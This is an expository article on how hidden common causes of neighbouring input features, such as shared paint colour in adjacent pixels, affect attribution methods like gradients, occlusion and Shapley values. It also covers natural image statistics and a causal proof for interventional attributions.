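# Hidden common causes of neighbouring input features, and what they do to attribution methods

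## Attribution scores, input features and hidden common causes

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. The inputs, such as pixels, words or columns of a table, are called input features, and each feature's score is called its attribution. Engineers use attributions to debug models, companies use them to satisfy regulators, and scientists use them to find patterns in data worth investigating.

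Most attribution methods have to change the input to compute a score. Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a red car and outputs a number for "car". Two adjacent pixels on the door are both red because of the same paint and light, and neither pixel made the other red. To score the first pixel, an attribution method turns it blue, leaves the second one red and runs the classifier again. The score is the resulting change in the output. But paint does not change colour one pixel at a time, and the training photographs probably contained few or no red doors with a single blue dot in that spot. An input like this, with a combination of values that the data never or hardly ever contain, is called an off-support input.

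The paint is a latent common cause, an unobserved variable that influences two or more input features and so makes them dependent. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) describes neighbouring pixels in these terms. The topic of a text is a similar common cause of its words.

### What happens to the other pixels while one gets its score

The model's output on an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features is f(x). A model with two pixels is enough to show how the families of methods differ. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ as its running example. If 1 stands for red and 0 for blue, the model outputs 1 when both pixels are red and 0 otherwise, and the photograph of the door is x = (1, 1).

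The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output in the direction of one feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \epsilon, \dots, x_d) - f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

The gradient method changes one pixel by a tiny amount and holds every other pixel at its value in the photograph. In the two-pixel model, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which is 1 here, so each pixel scores 1. Because the change is so small, the input stays close to the photograph, which is useful when odd inputs are a concern. But a gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, although the output rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1.

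Integrated gradients deal with levelling off by adding up slopes along a whole route. The user picks a baseline b, for instance an all-blue image, and the method computes

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 g_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

where g_i is the slope of the output in the direction of feature i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. Here the other features do not stay put. All of them slide together in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The scores then sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. From the baseline (0, 0) the route runs through the points (t, t), the slope for x₁ at each point is t, and each pixel scores ½. From the baseline (1, 0) the scores are 0 and 1, because the first pixel never moves. It is easy to overlook that the first route passes only through images in which the two pixels match, while the slope at each point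 still describes moving one pixel away from its neighbour.

Other methods take a feature, or a patch p of neighbouring features, out of the image altogether:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Sliding such a patch across a photograph and recording the change in output at each position is called occlusion. Every pixel outside the patch keeps its value. In the two-pixel model, replacing either pixel with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each pixel scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the output being explained. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 existing methods that work by removing features and sort them by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures (such as a prediction or an error), and how it condenses the results into a score. Hidden common causes matter mostly for the first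 choice. A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for each one, so methods replace the removed feature with zeros, a blur, a default value or values drawn from data.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. They require a function v(S), the output when only the features in the set S are known. The score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

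where π runs over all orders of the features and Pre_i^π is the set of features that come before i in the order π. In words, the method begins with everything removed, reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the change in output at its turn, and averages over all orders. So the other features appear in every mixture of present and absent. Two pixels have two orders. If absent pixels are blue, revealing pixel 1 first changes nothing, because pixel 2 is still blue, and revealing it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is ½. Occlusion is the single term of this sum in which the patch comes last. With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions sample orders, exploit the structure of a particular model, or give one score to a whole group of pixels.

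The formula does not specify v(S) when some features are absent. For example, the output when only pixel 1 is known is undefined until we choose how to set pixel 2, and there is more than one sensible choice when the two pixels share a cause.

### Seeing a red pixel and setting one

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For the car door, let Z be the paint, X₁ and X₂ the two pixels, and f the output. (Capital letters stand for quantities that vary from photograph to photograph, small letters for particular values.) The graph has four arrows:

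Z → X₁, Z → X₂, X₁ → f, X₂ → f

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) draw the same graph with three features in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For continuous features, *MCIR* (2026) models a shared cause as X₁ = aL + E₁ and X₂ = aL + E₂, where L is an unobserved standard normal variable and E₁ and E₂ are independent noise. The features are independent when a = 0, and their covariance is a².

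In the two-pixel graph, suppose half of all doors are red and half are blue. Each pixel shows the colour of the paint nine times in ten. Otherwise, a reflection or a speck of dirt makes it show the other colour, and these errors occur independently in the two pixels.

Among the photographs with X₁ = 1, where the first pixel is red, the paint is red 90% of the time. The second pixel is therefore red with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the output x₁x₂ averages 0.82. The first pixel is evidence about the paint, which affects the colour of both pixels, but it has no influence on the second pixel.

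Someone who instead opens every file and writes a 1 into the first pixel, whatever stood there before, is setting it. Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(X₁ = 1), and the name for it is an intervention. In the graph, an intervention erases the arrow from Z to X₁, since the paint no longer has any say in that pixel. The second pixel is still whatever the paint made it, red in half of the files, and the output averages 0.5. The general formulas differ in one factor:

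$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_1 = x_1] = \sum_{x_2} f(x_1, x_2)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \sum_{x_2} f(x_1, x_2)\, p(x_2)$$

The gap between 0.82 and 0.5 comes from a confounder, which is a common cause of a feature and of the outcome whose dependence on that feature is being measured. Here the confounder is Z, which causes X₁ directly and affects the output through X₂. Neither formula contains Z, so both can be computed without measuring the paint. If there were a third pixel, intervening on X₁ would also leave the dependence between X₂ and X₃ intact, so the second formula would use their joint distribution p(x₂, x₃).

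### Three ways to fill the gap

The same choice arises whenever a method removes features and draws replacements from data. Independent sampling draws each feature's replacement separately from that feature's own distribution. Marginal sampling draws the replacements jointly, for example by copying all the removed pixels from one randomly chosen photograph. The replacements then keep their dependence on each other but ignore the remaining features. Conditional sampling draws replacements that are likely given the remaining features.

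With two pixels and the invented numbers, two cases separate the three:

| Sampling | Pixel 2 removed, pixel 1 stays red: chance that the new pixel 2 is red | Both pixels removed: chance that the new pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Conditional | 0.82 | 0.82 |

When only one feature is removed, independent and marginal sampling are the same. They differ when two features are removed together, because independent sampling then produces mismatched pairs half the time, whereas only 18% of the actual doors have them. For the same model and photograph, removing the second pixel lowers the average output of x₁x₂ from 1 to 0.5 under marginal sampling and to 0.82 under conditional sampling, so the pixel's score is 0.5 or 0.18 depending on the method.

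Independent sampling assumes that each removed feature is unrelated to every other feature. Marginal sampling assumes only that the removed features, as a group, are unrelated to the features that stay. Conditional sampling makes neither assumption, but it requires an estimate of how likely each replacement is given the features that stay, which for a photograph means building a second model. If the features are independent, all three procedures are equivalent.

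Covert and colleagues classify Quantitative Input Influence, an early Shapley method, as using independent sampling. They classify KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model by regression, as using marginal sampling, along with permutation tests, which shuffle one column of a dataset and record the loss of accuracy. Prediction Difference Analysis, a relative of occlusion, uses conditional sampling. Occlusion itself sets the removed pixels to zero without sampling, so, like independent and marginal sampling, it ignores the surrounding pixels.

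*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses "interventional" to mean marginal and "observational" to mean conditional. The paper uses these names because, in the two formulas above, drawing X₂ from p(x₂) gives the average after setting X₁, while drawing it from p(x₂ | x₁) gives the average after observing X₁.

### Three questions put to one score

Suppose a classifier reads the first pixel of the door and ignores the second. The score the second pixel should get depends on what the person asking wants to know, and people use the same score to answer at least three different questions.

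One question is what the model's output depends on. Here the second pixel should get a zero, since editing it cannot change the output. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a bank turns down a loan and the applicant wants to know what would have to change for this particular algorithm to produce a different decision. The outcome here is the number the program returns. Janzing and colleagues formalize this by giving each feature two variables, one for the object's true property and one for the value plugged into the algorithm, which are normally equal. Editing the image file changes the plugged-in value but not the car, so answering this question requires no knowledge of what causes what on the street.

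We can also ask what information the data carry. By that standard the second pixel deserves substantial credit, because it carries nearly as much information about the paint as the first, and anyone who knew only the second could predict the classifier's output fairly well. Chen and colleagues give the example of gene activity in patients with leukaemia. A biologist who trains a model to predict the response to a drug may not care about that particular model, since many others would fit equally well, and may want to credit every gene that is informative about the response.

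The third question is what causes the label in the world. The gene example already comes close to this question, because the biologist ranks genes to find those that determine the response. A gene can be informative only because it shares a regulator with the gene that matters, and a treatment aimed at the informative gene would then do nothing. *MCIR*, whose method scores features by statistical information, states that the method uses only observed variables, cannot recover the hidden L, and does not identify causal effects. *CAS* (2026) notes that explaining a model's output does not by itself explain what an intervention would do to the real outcome.

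In photographs, causation often runs in the opposite direction from the model's computation. The model computes "car" from the pixels, but the car on the street caused both the pixels and the labeller's choice of "car". Repainting the car's door would change thousands of pixels without changing the correct label. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) treats background, brightness and viewpoint as common causes C of the image X and the label Y, along the path X ← C → Y. This is a stronger claim than saying that two pixels share a cause, because C also affects the correct label. A light source that reddens two neighbouring pixels need not affect whether the object is a car.

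Readers easily slip from the first question to the third. For example, Sarpong and Commey report that some published applied work uses attribution scores alone to claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. A score computed by editing pixels in a file can support that claim only with additional assumptions about how the pixels, the label and their hidden causes are related.

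## Measurements of data: why neighbouring features move together

We made up the 82% match rate for the two pixels on the car door. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how the values of real neighbouring pixels are related, often to understand eyes and brains. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) starts from the long-standing assumption that evolution and development adapted sensory neurons to the statistics of what they sense. The same measurements help us judge attribution methods, because each method assumes something about how a pixel depends on the others.

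### Pixels in photographs

For *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek took 70 photographs in the woods of New Jersey in spring, mainly of trees, rocks, hillside and a stream, and kept the central 256 × 256 pixels of each. They measured contrast as the logarithm of each pixel's brightness, shifted so that every photograph averaged zero, and then averaged it over square boxes of increasing size. If the pixels were independent, these averages would tend towards a bell curve as the boxes grew. But even for boxes of 32 × 32 pixels, which each hold about a thousand pixels, the averages did not follow a bell curve, and their distribution differed from that of single pixels only in width. Ruderman and Bialek conclude that pixels are correlated over very long distances.

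A power spectrum describes this dependence in another form. Any photograph is a sum of light and dark waves, some broad and some fine, and the spectrum S(k) gives the strength of the waves with k cycles per degree of view. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) defines it as the Fourier transform of the correlation between two pixels as a function of their separation. If pixels were independent, the spectrum would be flat. In the woods it was instead

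$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19 \pm 0.01$$

over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies, so broad waves were much stronger than fine ones. To get a feel for how much stronger, we can extend the formula down to zero frequency and add up the variance of all waves below some frequency K. Because an image has two dimensions, the number of waves at frequency k grows in proportion to k, and the total variance grows as K^0.19. The lowest tenth of the frequency range then contains about 65% of the variance. With independent pixels it would contain 1%.

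This spectrum corresponds to a correlation proportional to q^(−η) between pixels a distance q apart (*Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, 2012). With η = 0.19, the correlation falls by only 12% each time the distance doubles. To fit real photographs at all distances, Lee, Mumford and Huang had to add a constant and a linear term, though the power law dominates at short range (*Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, 2001).

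The pattern also appears beyond the New Jersey images. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 in a spectrum averaged over 12,000 patches from a different collection. The pattern also persists when someone shrinks a photograph to fit a network's input size. Lee and colleagues measured the difference between adjacent pixels at full size and after averaging blocks of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pixels. The distributions of the differences were nearly the same for all three block sizes, but the full-size distribution differed.

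Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Ruderman and Bialek calculated how much information an array of light receptors could convey about scenes with the spectrum they had measured. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1000, each receptor has a capacity of about 5 bits per image but conveys less than 2 because of this overlap. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) estimated the redundancy directly from a large collection of natural images. Relations between pairs of pixels accounted for 50%, and relations among three pixels added only 4%. This is encouraging for methods that model pixels in pairs, although it doesn't rule out structure that appears only in larger groups.

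How far correlations extend also depends on which property of the image we measure. Cecchi, Rao and colleagues (2010), in *Statistics of natural scenes and cortical color processing*, found that the correlation between edge orientations drops quickly with distance, while colours stay correlated over longer distances. For example, a red door has edges running in several directions but is red all over.

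### Objects that cover one another

A common explanation for these correlations, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) also gives, is that a photograph is a collage of unrelated objects of many sizes. The "dead leaves" model turns this explanation into a recipe for artificial images. Its name comes from leaves piling up on the ground. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the recipe has four steps:

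1. Pick a random position and a random radius r for a disk. Small disks are much more common than large ones, with a probability density proportional to 1/r³.
2. Paint the whole disk one random shade of grey.
3. Place further disks behind the existing ones, so that they show only through the gaps, until no gap remains.
4. Average each block of 16 × 16 fine pixels into one final pixel, much as a camera sensor averages the light that falls on it.

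The 1/r³ rule comes from scale invariance, as it is the distribution of sizes for which enlarging all the images leaves their statistics unchanged. The rule can only hold between a smallest and a largest radius, which Lee and colleagues set to 1/8 of a pixel and 2048 pixels. Without a lower limit, microscopic disks would cover everything, and without an upper limit a single disk would almost surely fill the frame.

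In this model we can calculate the correlation between two pixels from the hidden objects. Take two points a distance x apart and look at the disks from front to back. The first disk to cover at least one of the points settles the question. If it covers both, the points share a shade. If it covers only one, the other point gets its shade from a different disk. Let p₂ be the probability that a disk covers both points and p₁ the probability that it covers exactly one. Then

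$$P_{\text{same}}(x) = \frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x) + p_2(x)}, \qquad C(x) = C_0\, P_{\text{same}}(x)$$

where C(x) is the covariance of the two points and C₀ is the variance of the shades. Different disks have independent shades, so only pairs on the same disk contribute to the covariance. In other words, the correlation between two points equals the probability that they lie on the same object. With the radii above, the formula gives about 0.58 for points one pixel apart, 0.42 at four pixels, 0.29 at sixteen and 0.14 at 128. These values are for the sharp image before the last step. When Lee and colleagues fitted the averaged images, the share of pairs that behaved like points on one object was higher.

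They compared 1,000 such images with about 4,000 photographs from the Netherlands and 214 from Bristol. Between 2 and 32 pixels, the exponent η was 0.19 in photographs and 0.16 in the artificial images. The two kinds of image diverged at distances beyond about a tenth of the image size, possibly because photographs contain sky.

We can infer little about the cause from the spectrum alone. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* argues that occlusion, meaning objects hiding one another, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a power-law spectrum. Mammograms also have such spectra, although X-rays pass through tissue and form images quite differently. Lee and colleagues themselves show a scale-invariant image made of Gaussian noise, which contains no objects.

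Better evidence for objects comes from the joint distribution of two pixels' brightness. If the collage idea is right, this distribution should be a mixture of pairs on the same object, with similar values, and pairs on different objects, with unrelated values. Lee and colleagues fitted such a mixture to photographs, and it agreed well at separations from 2 to 128 pixels. Contrary to the simple model, however, the brightness difference between pixels on the "same" object grew with the distance between them. They take this as a sign that objects have parts, which have parts of their own, as a forest has trees and trees have leaves. A pixel therefore has several hidden causes, some shared with only a few neighbours and others with half the picture.

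### One hidden multiplier for a whole neighbourhood

A second kind of hidden cause affects how strongly brightness varies in a region. A filter computes a weighted sum of nearby pixels, such as the left side minus the right side, and its response is large at an edge. Responses of neighbouring filters can depend on each other even when they are almost uncorrelated. *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (Wainwright and Simoncelli, 1999) reports that the typical size of one response grows with the size of neighbouring responses. The sign of a response remains hard to predict, so the correlation stays close to zero.

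Music has the same property. Ruderman and Bialek plotted five minutes of *The Blue Danube* and found far more values near zero and far more extreme values than a bell curve would have. This happens because quiet and loud passages each last a while. Turning the volume down in loud passages and up in quiet ones could remove the effect.

The Gaussian scale mixture gives this volume knob a mathematical form. Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky (2000), in *Random cascades on wavelet trees*, define it as

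$$c = \sqrt{z}\; u$$

where c is a list of neighbouring responses, u is a list of Gaussian random numbers, and z is a single positive number, independent of u, that multiplies all of them. Portilla, Strela and colleagues (2003), in *Image Denoising using Scale Mixtures of Gaussians in the Wavelet Domain*, use one such hidden multiplier for each neighbourhood of responses. As for what z might be physically, *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) mentions the properties of a surface and the intensity and direction of the light. Sunlight on bark strengthens all the small contrasts in the bark together.

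For example, let √z be 1 in half of all places, such as smooth paint, and 3 in the other half, such as foliage. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent with variance 1. The two responses then have zero correlation, and each exceeds 3 in absolute value about 16% of the time. But if the first exceeds 3, the place is almost certainly foliage, and the probability that the second does too rises to 31%. A procedure that fills in removed features using only correlations would treat these responses as unrelated.

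If we knew z, dividing both responses by √z would give back u₁ and u₂, which are independent in this example. In a real photograph z is hidden, so we have to estimate it from the surroundings. Ruderman and Bialek did something close to this when they subtracted the local average from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation. With 5 × 5 neighbourhoods, the result was nearly Gaussian. Wainwright and Simoncelli derive an estimator of z for filter responses and show that dividing by the estimate can also make the responses Gaussian. But responses that are each Gaussian can still depend on each other. An imperfect estimate of z leaves some dependence, and the division doesn't remove the dependence caused by objects that cover one another, which the scale mixture leaves out.

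### Causes in the camera and the file

Some of the dependence between pixels arises after the light has left the scene. Blur is the simplest case. If the light at adjacent spots were independent and each pixel recorded the average of two adjacent spots, neighbouring pixels would share one spot and their correlation would be 0.5. If each pixel averaged three spots in a row, the correlation would be 2/3.

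Colour processing also makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other. Most digital cameras measure only red, green or blue at each point of the sensor and estimate the two missing colours from nearby points, so about two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are calculated from neighbours. Resizing has a similar effect, since shrinking an image usually averages pixels and enlarging it fills the gaps between them. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds their strengths. A rounding error in one pattern affects pixels throughout the block but none outside it, so two adjacent pixels can depend on each other a little differently if a block boundary runs between them.

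Colour interpolation complicates the claim that pixels never cause one another, because a red value measured at one point on the sensor helps determine the red value at the next point in the file. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend the claim by arguing that someone can paint part of an image an odd colour without changing the neighbouring pixels. This holds for a finished image file, but changing a raw sensor reading would change several pixels in the file.

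### Moving the hidden cause of a digit

In a generative network, unlike in a photograph, we can vary the hidden causes and watch how the pixels change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers, called latents, and learns to rebuild the image from them. Their variant, a conditional beta-VAE, also receives the digit's label, and a setting called β pushes the latents to describe separate properties of the image. They set β to 10 and used ten on-off variables c₀ to c₉ for the digits and ten continuous latents z₀ to z₉ for everything else.

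After training they kept only the decoder, the half that turns latents into images. Here the latents are the inputs and each pixel is an output, so the usual direction is reversed. For each digit k and each pixel x_ij, they calculated

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{ij} \mid do(c_k = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[x_{ij} \mid do(c_k = 0)]$$

which is the average change in the pixel when someone switches digit k on. The average runs over random values of the continuous latents. Switching on a digit raised the pixels where that digit's strokes lie. They then fixed the digit at 8 and moved one continuous latent at a time from −3 to 3, nearly its whole range. One latent, z₀, seemed to rotate the 8, and another, z₆, seemed to change its size. The other eight had no visible effect.

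When z₀ changes, pixels all along the strokes of the 8 change together, as the two pixels on the car door do when the paint changes. The test shows that the scores match what the decoder does, which for the continuous latents was checked by looking at the images. It can't show that handwriting works the way the decoder does, because the decoder produces pixels from latents by construction. It also doesn't show that a network will find the right hidden causes, since people attached the labels "rotation" and "size" afterwards.

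### Other data, other causes

Neighbouring pixels usually move together only because they share a cause. In other kinds of data, features may also influence each other, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from correlations.

Suppose we record a reservoir's water level once a day as high or low, the two are equally common, and tomorrow's level matches today's with probability 0.82. Each combination of values on two consecutive days is then exactly as frequent as it is for the two pixels on the door. But if someone fills the reservoir today, tomorrow's level is high with probability 0.82, whereas setting the first pixel to red left the second one red with probability 0.5. Many time series resemble the reservoir because quantities such as a bank balance, body temperature or an aircraft's speed carry over from one moment to the next. Neighbouring values often share causes too, as when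 cold weather raises the demand for heating on both Monday and Tuesday.

Text mixes the two structures more thoroughly. In an article about a hospital, the topic makes both "nurse" and "dose" likely. Similarly, a writer who has several books in mind uses the plural for both "these" and "books". But an earlier word can also influence a later one, as when a writer who has started a sentence with "neither" probably continues with "nor". In a network that generates text by taking each output as its next input, earlier inputs directly affect later ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that this feedback violates the assumption that inputs do not cause one another, and they calculate the scores differently for these networks.

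In genomes, the features are often variants, places where people's DNA differs. A parent passes on long stretches of chromosome in one piece, so nearby variants tend to arrive together. The shared cause is an ancestor's chromosome, and changing one variant would not change the next. Over the generations the stretches break up through recombination, in which the two copies of a chromosome swap segments. If this separates two variants with probability r per generation, their covariance after t generations of random mating is

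$$D_t = (1 - r)^t D_0$$

For human variants a million DNA letters apart, r is roughly 0.01, and 37% of the covariance remains after 100 generations. For variants ten thousand letters apart, 99% remains. The recombination rate varies along the chromosome, so two pairs of variants the same distance apart can differ a lot in how correlated they are. Distant variants can also be correlated if a dataset mixes people with different ancestry.

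Tables have the least structure in common with one another. In a bank's table of loan applicants, age influences both years of employment and savings, while income influences savings directly. The monthly payment may be calculated from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. Adjacent columns may be unrelated, since somebody chose their order for convenience.

### Four assumptions about the data

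Attribution methods and the models that supply their replacement values rely on some mix of four assumptions: features are independent, no feature causes another, a feature depends mainly on its near neighbours, and this dependence is the same at every position. Methods that fill in removed pixels from their surroundings often make the last two assumptions.

In photographs, near neighbours provide most of the information needed to predict a small patch. But the sky to the left of a tree trunk also resembles the sky to the right, even though the trunk separates them. Lee and colleagues note that models based on interactions between pixels and their neighbourhoods usually fail to reproduce this long-range dependence.

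The dependence is more uniform in some collections than in others. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) divides one photograph of a savanna in Botswana into fifteen patches and finds an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 across their spectra. Lee and colleagues found bigger differences in the photographs from Bristol, which people had divided by hand into types of scenery. The spectrum fell as 1/k^1.8 for vegetation, 1/k^2.3 for man-made objects, 1/k^1.4 for roads and only 1/k for sky. A model of the average photograph will therefore be wrong about the sky in particular, and so about the top of the image if the sky is always there.

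The table applies the four assumptions to the way each kind of data arises, not to edits of a stored input.

| Data | Features are independent | No feature causes another | Mainly near neighbours matter | Same dependence at every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No. Objects, light and the camera affect many pixels. | Reasonable for a finished file. Colour interpolation is an exception inside the camera. | Reasonable for small gaps, poor for large objects and partly hidden ones. | Reasonable for varied scenes, poor for centred digits and faces. |
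| Text | No. Words share a topic and a grammar. | No. Earlier words influence later ones. | Partly. A pronoun can refer to a name several sentences back. | Partly. Grammar applies throughout, but greetings come first. |
| Time series | Rarely, since most quantities carry over. | Often false, as with the reservoir. | Reasonable if the past fades quickly, poor with weekly or yearly cycles. | Reasonable only while conditions stay steady. |
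| Genetic variants | No within a region. Reasonable across chromosomes if ancestry is uniform. | Reasonable. Inheritance links them. | Mostly, but mixed ancestry links distant variants. | No. Recombination rates vary. |
| Tables | Rarely. | Often false. Some columns are computed from others. | Meaningless, because column order is arbitrary. | Meaningless for the same reason. |

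## Causal theory: setting one input when the inputs share a cause

Neighbouring pixels in a finished image file depend strongly on each other statistically, but no pixel causes another. An attribution method can handle such inputs if its mathematics requires only that no input causes another, but not if it requires the inputs to be independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method for neural networks sets one input to a value and averages the network's output over the other inputs. They proved that this average is a causal effect even when the inputs share hidden causes.

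### A network written as a causal model

The proof treats the network as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables and a function that computes each variable from its causes. Exogenous variables come from outside the model and supply all of its randomness. Endogenous variables follow from the exogenous ones and from each other. For the two pixels on the car door, the exogenous variables are the paint Z and the dirt or reflection at each pixel, N₁ and N₂. The first pixel, X₁, is a function of Z and N₁, the second, X₂, is a function of Z and N₂, and the output is f(X₁, X₂). An intervention do(X₁ = α) replaces the function for X₁ with the constant α and leaves every other function unchanged.

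Every feedforward network, one in which signals run only from earlier layers to later ones, corresponds to such a model because each neuron is already a function of the layer before it (Proposition 1). Corollary 1.1 removes the hidden layers by substitution, leaving only the inputs, their hidden causes and the output. For example, if a hidden neuron computes h = x₁ + x₂ and the output neuron computes h², the reduced model has the single function (x₁ + x₂)².

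In this reduced model, the score of input i at the value α is its average causal effect:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \frac{1}{h_i - l_i}\int_{l_i}^{h_i} \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = t)]\, dt$$

Here l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values the input can take. The second term is the baseline, the average output when the input is set to a value drawn uniformly from its range. Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose the uniform distribution for lack of better information but allow users to substitute another distribution or a single reference value.

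For the model x₁x₂, setting the first pixel to α gives an average output of α/2, because the second pixel is red in half of the files. If α ranges from 0 to 1, the baseline is ¼, so a red pixel scores ¼ and a blue one −¼. If the range is 0 to 2 instead, the baseline rises to ½ and the red pixel scores 0, although the network and the photograph are the same. The difference between red and blue is ½ in both cases. Comparing the scores for two values of one input is therefore safer than interpreting the sign of a single score.

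Averaging over the other inputs also means that a score no longer depends on the rest of the particular photograph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this an advantage over integrated gradients. They take the function ab, the baseline (2, 2) and the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100). They call it misleading that integrated gradients score a at about 3.5 for the first input and 51 for the second, although a is 3 in both. Their own method gives a the same score both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second, so someone who wants to explain one particular prediction may well prefer the scores that differ.

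### Why the other inputs stay as they were

To compute E[f | do(x_i = α)], we need to know how the other inputs are distributed after the intervention. Proposition 2 states that the input we set is d-separated from all the others. D-separation is a test for independence that uses only the arrows in a causal graph. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path as long as we don't select cases by the collider's value or by its effects.

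For the two pixels, the proof goes as follows:

1. Before the intervention, the path X₁ ← Z → X₂ is open, so the pixels are dependent.
2. The intervention erases the arrow from Z to X₁, which breaks this path.
3. The path X₁ → f ← X₂ remains, but the output f is a collider and blocks it.
4. There are no other paths, because no pixel causes another.

Setting one input therefore does not change the distribution of any other input, so p(x_j | do(x_i = α)) = p(x_j) (Corollary 2.1). The corollary applies to the other inputs one at a time, but the method also depends on how they vary together. By the same argument, their joint distribution does not change either, because no open path leads from the input we set to any of the others.

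Step 3 means that the average must include all files, whatever the model outputs for them. Suppose we set the first pixel to red in every file and keep only the files whose output x₁x₂ is 0. The second pixel is blue in all of them. If we instead set the first pixel to blue, every file has output 0, so we keep them all, and the second pixel is red in half of them. Selecting by output has made the second pixel depend on the first, even though we set the first one ourselves.

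Step 4 rests on the paint-brush argument that someone can recolour one spot of an image without changing its neighbours. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, using images partly hidden by random colour patches. A patch leaves the uncovered pixels unchanged, and the result is still a valid image. They add that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent, so covering pixels only disrupts correlations.

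This is almost true by definition in their causal model, because each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, and whoever runs the test sets all of these variables freely. They warn that the assumption may fail for models said to learn causes as well as correlations, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then compute the answer from them.

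### A weak assumption and a strong one

The proofs of Propositions 1 and 2 make different assumptions about the inputs. To prove Proposition 1, Chattopadhyay and colleagues give each input its own noise variable, independent of the others. That would make the inputs independent, and the two door pixels would match half the time instead of 82% of the time. In the proof of Proposition 2, they allow inputs to share exogenous causes. The mismatch is harmless because Proposition 1 is only the claim that some causal model fits the network, and its proof still works if the inputs share their noise. But a reader who stops at the first proof could conclude that the method requires independent inputs.

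The paper's propositions need only the weak assumption that no input causes another. They don't need the strong assumption that the inputs are independent, or even that they are uncorrelated, but the paper adds to the confusion by comparing its setting with the common practice of removing correlations between inputs before training. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) formally defines the weak assumption by calling variables causally independent if setting any of them never changes the values of the rest. Two pixels that show the same patch of paint satisfy this definition but are far from statistically independent.

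*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) raises an objection to its own assumption that also concerns the strong version. The paper says pixel independence might seem far-fetched, since pixels that show a cat's ear should have pixels nearby that show an eye. This correlation is compatible with the weak assumption.

The difference between the two assumptions can change a score from large to zero. Take the model f = x₁x₂x₃, where each input is standard normal and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 because of a shared cause. If we set x₁ = a and draw the other two jointly, the average output is

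$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_1 = a)] = a\, \mathbb{E}[x_2 x_3] = 0.9a$$

since x₂ and x₃ usually have the same sign. If we draw them independently, their product averages 0, and x₁ appears to have no average effect at any value. Only the joint draw gives the causal effect, because setting x₁ does nothing to the dependence between x₂ and x₃.

If x₁ is independent of x₂ and x₃, the hidden cause shared by x₂ and x₃ surprisingly affects only the score of x₁. Setting x₂ = a gives a times the average of x₁x₃, which is 0, and setting x₃ = a also gives 0. Suppose the inputs were brightness values, and new photographs taken under different light lowered the correlation between x₂ and x₃ to 0.2. The score of x₁ would fall from 0.9a to 0.2a even though the network is the same.

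Now suppose x₁ shares the cause as well and all three pairs have a correlation of 0.9. Setting x₁ = a still gives an average of 0.9a, because the intervention cuts x₁ off from the cause. Observing x₁ = a gives an average of 0.09a + 0.81a³, because a high x₁ is evidence that the other two are high. At a = 2, the two averages are 1.8 and 6.66.

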